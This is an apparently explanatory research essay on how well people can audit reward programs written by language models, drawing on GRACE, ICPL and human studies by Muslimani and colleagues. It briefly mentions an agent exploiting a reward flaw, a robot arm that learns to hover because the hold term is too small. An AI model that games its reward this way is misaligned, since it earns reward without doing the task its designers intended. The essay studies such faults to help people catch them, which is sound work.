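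Some of its comments are also wrong. One describes a bonus for negative values of `state[0]`, which the comment calls typical of the expert. If $x$ is that value, the lines that use it add up to:

$$2\min(0,x) - 2\max(0,x) - 0.5\max(0,-x)$$

This is −2.5 at $x=-1$ and −2 at $x=1$, so the program penalises negative values, and slightly more than positive ones. A person who read only the comments would believe the opposite. GRACE's hopper agents still did almost as well as agents trained on the task's own reward, so the mistake may have done little harm.

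Reusable code could reduce how much a person has to read, because they could check a shared function once and then trust it wherever it appears. When GRACE wrote a single reward for many grid-world tasks, it created many new modules early in the search but mostly reused existing ones after the tenth generation. It reused a function for the agent's position at least five times, and after reorganising the code around generation 30, it relied heavily on a module that summarises goals. But if a shared function had the wrong colour code for yellow, it would corrupt the reward for every task with yellow objects.

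### Tests with people

No published study appears to have shown people a reward program written by a language model and asked them to predict the trained agent's behaviour or find planted faults. Roboticists rated ROSETTA's code, but they judged how well it matched a comment. The closest evidence comes from rewards written by people.

Muslimani and colleagues (2025) had 11 reinforcement learning practitioners choose between pairs of rewards for a version of Singh and colleagues' hungry agent. The practitioners first reviewed clips ranked by how well the agent avoided hunger. Although the rewards depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty, practitioners who saw just the rewards picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. More than half did no better than chance. One found it "very hard to just look at the reward function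 and guess what will happen". When practitioners also saw each reward's trajectory alignment coefficient, they were right 93% of the time.

These pairs were probably harder than average, because the researchers looked for rewards that differed in scale or ranked states misleadingly. The coefficient also had an advantage in the comparison because it used a ranking of behaviour by the task's own score. Three of the 11 people made every choice correctly without help. Still, if practitioners struggle with a reward with only two variables, there is little reason to assume they can predict the effect of a 40-line program. Meaningful names and comments might help, but a longer program also has more terms that can interact.

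The later spacecraft-landing study by Muslimani and colleagues supports the same conclusion. All the practitioners had pseudocode for the eight reward terms. Those who worked without the coefficient adjusted the weights about 50 times on average, yet most of their final rewards seem to have failed.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), some participants saw a breakdown of an agent's rewards in a strategy game. The agent's estimates of future reward had a bug that made it overestimate the harm from certain events. Only eight participants pointed this out, and all eight had seen the breakdown. It showed reward values instead of code, but the result suggests that separate, named terms can help at least some people find faults.

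Researchers have also tested how well people understand a reward by asking them to predict an agent's actions or identify its best path, although *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) found no comprehensive way to assess this understanding. Both tests would suit reward programs well, since readers could predict what an agent will do and researchers could then train the agent and check the predictions.

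### What the code does not contain

On a real robot, the cube's position is usually a neural network's estimate. The line that requires the cube to be within 2 cm of the marker looks the same as in a simulator, but if the estimate can be off by 3 cm, the program may give the hold bonus when the cube is 5 cm away. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* points out that the variables these programs need are often noisy or unavailable outside simulators.

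Sapora and colleagues suggest that future reward programs could call object detectors or include small trainable networks, which would allow rewards for tasks such as "navigate to the cat". But a person who reads `sees_cat(image)` can't tell which images the detector mistakes for a cat. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that vision-language models may eventually produce reward values directly, which would leave no code to read.

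Length also makes a reward program hard to check. GRACE's timer program has 220 lines, of which only about 40 calculate the reward. Most of the rest extract times from the request and the phone's screen, and the mistake about half an hour is in that part. A search that wrote 80 such programs would produce 17,600 lines, so a person would probably read only the winner or the changes between versions. In later rounds, the changes are mostly to weights. These changes are easy to spot but hard to judge without arithmetic like that in the cube audit.

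Even someone who understands the reward perfectly can tell from it only which behaviour earns the most. Whether the agent learns that behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm and the physics of the environment, which are not part of the reward program.

### Reading and watching

As these examples show, a person can find different faults by reading the reward than by watching a video of the agent. Reading is therefore useful even though a video shows what the agent does.

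| Fault | Reading the code | Watching rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| ICPL's running program reduces the force penalty as force grows | Visible in one line | Invisible, because the term is too small to affect the gait |
| The timer program rewards one minute when the user asks for half an hour | Visible in the lines that look for digits | Visible only if someone makes such a request |
| The cube program's hold term is too small | Easy to miss without adding up rewards | Obvious if the arm learns to hover |
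| The arm's elbow swings through a person's space | Noticeable only if the reader thinks of the elbow | Obvious from a suitable camera angle |

Reading the timer code can also help a person decide which requests to try on the policy, and seeing the arm hover in a video can prompt them to compare the hold term with the length of the rollout. But a person who both reads the code and watches the videos can still miss a problem that no reward term measures and no camera shows, such as an arm that presses too hard on a patient.
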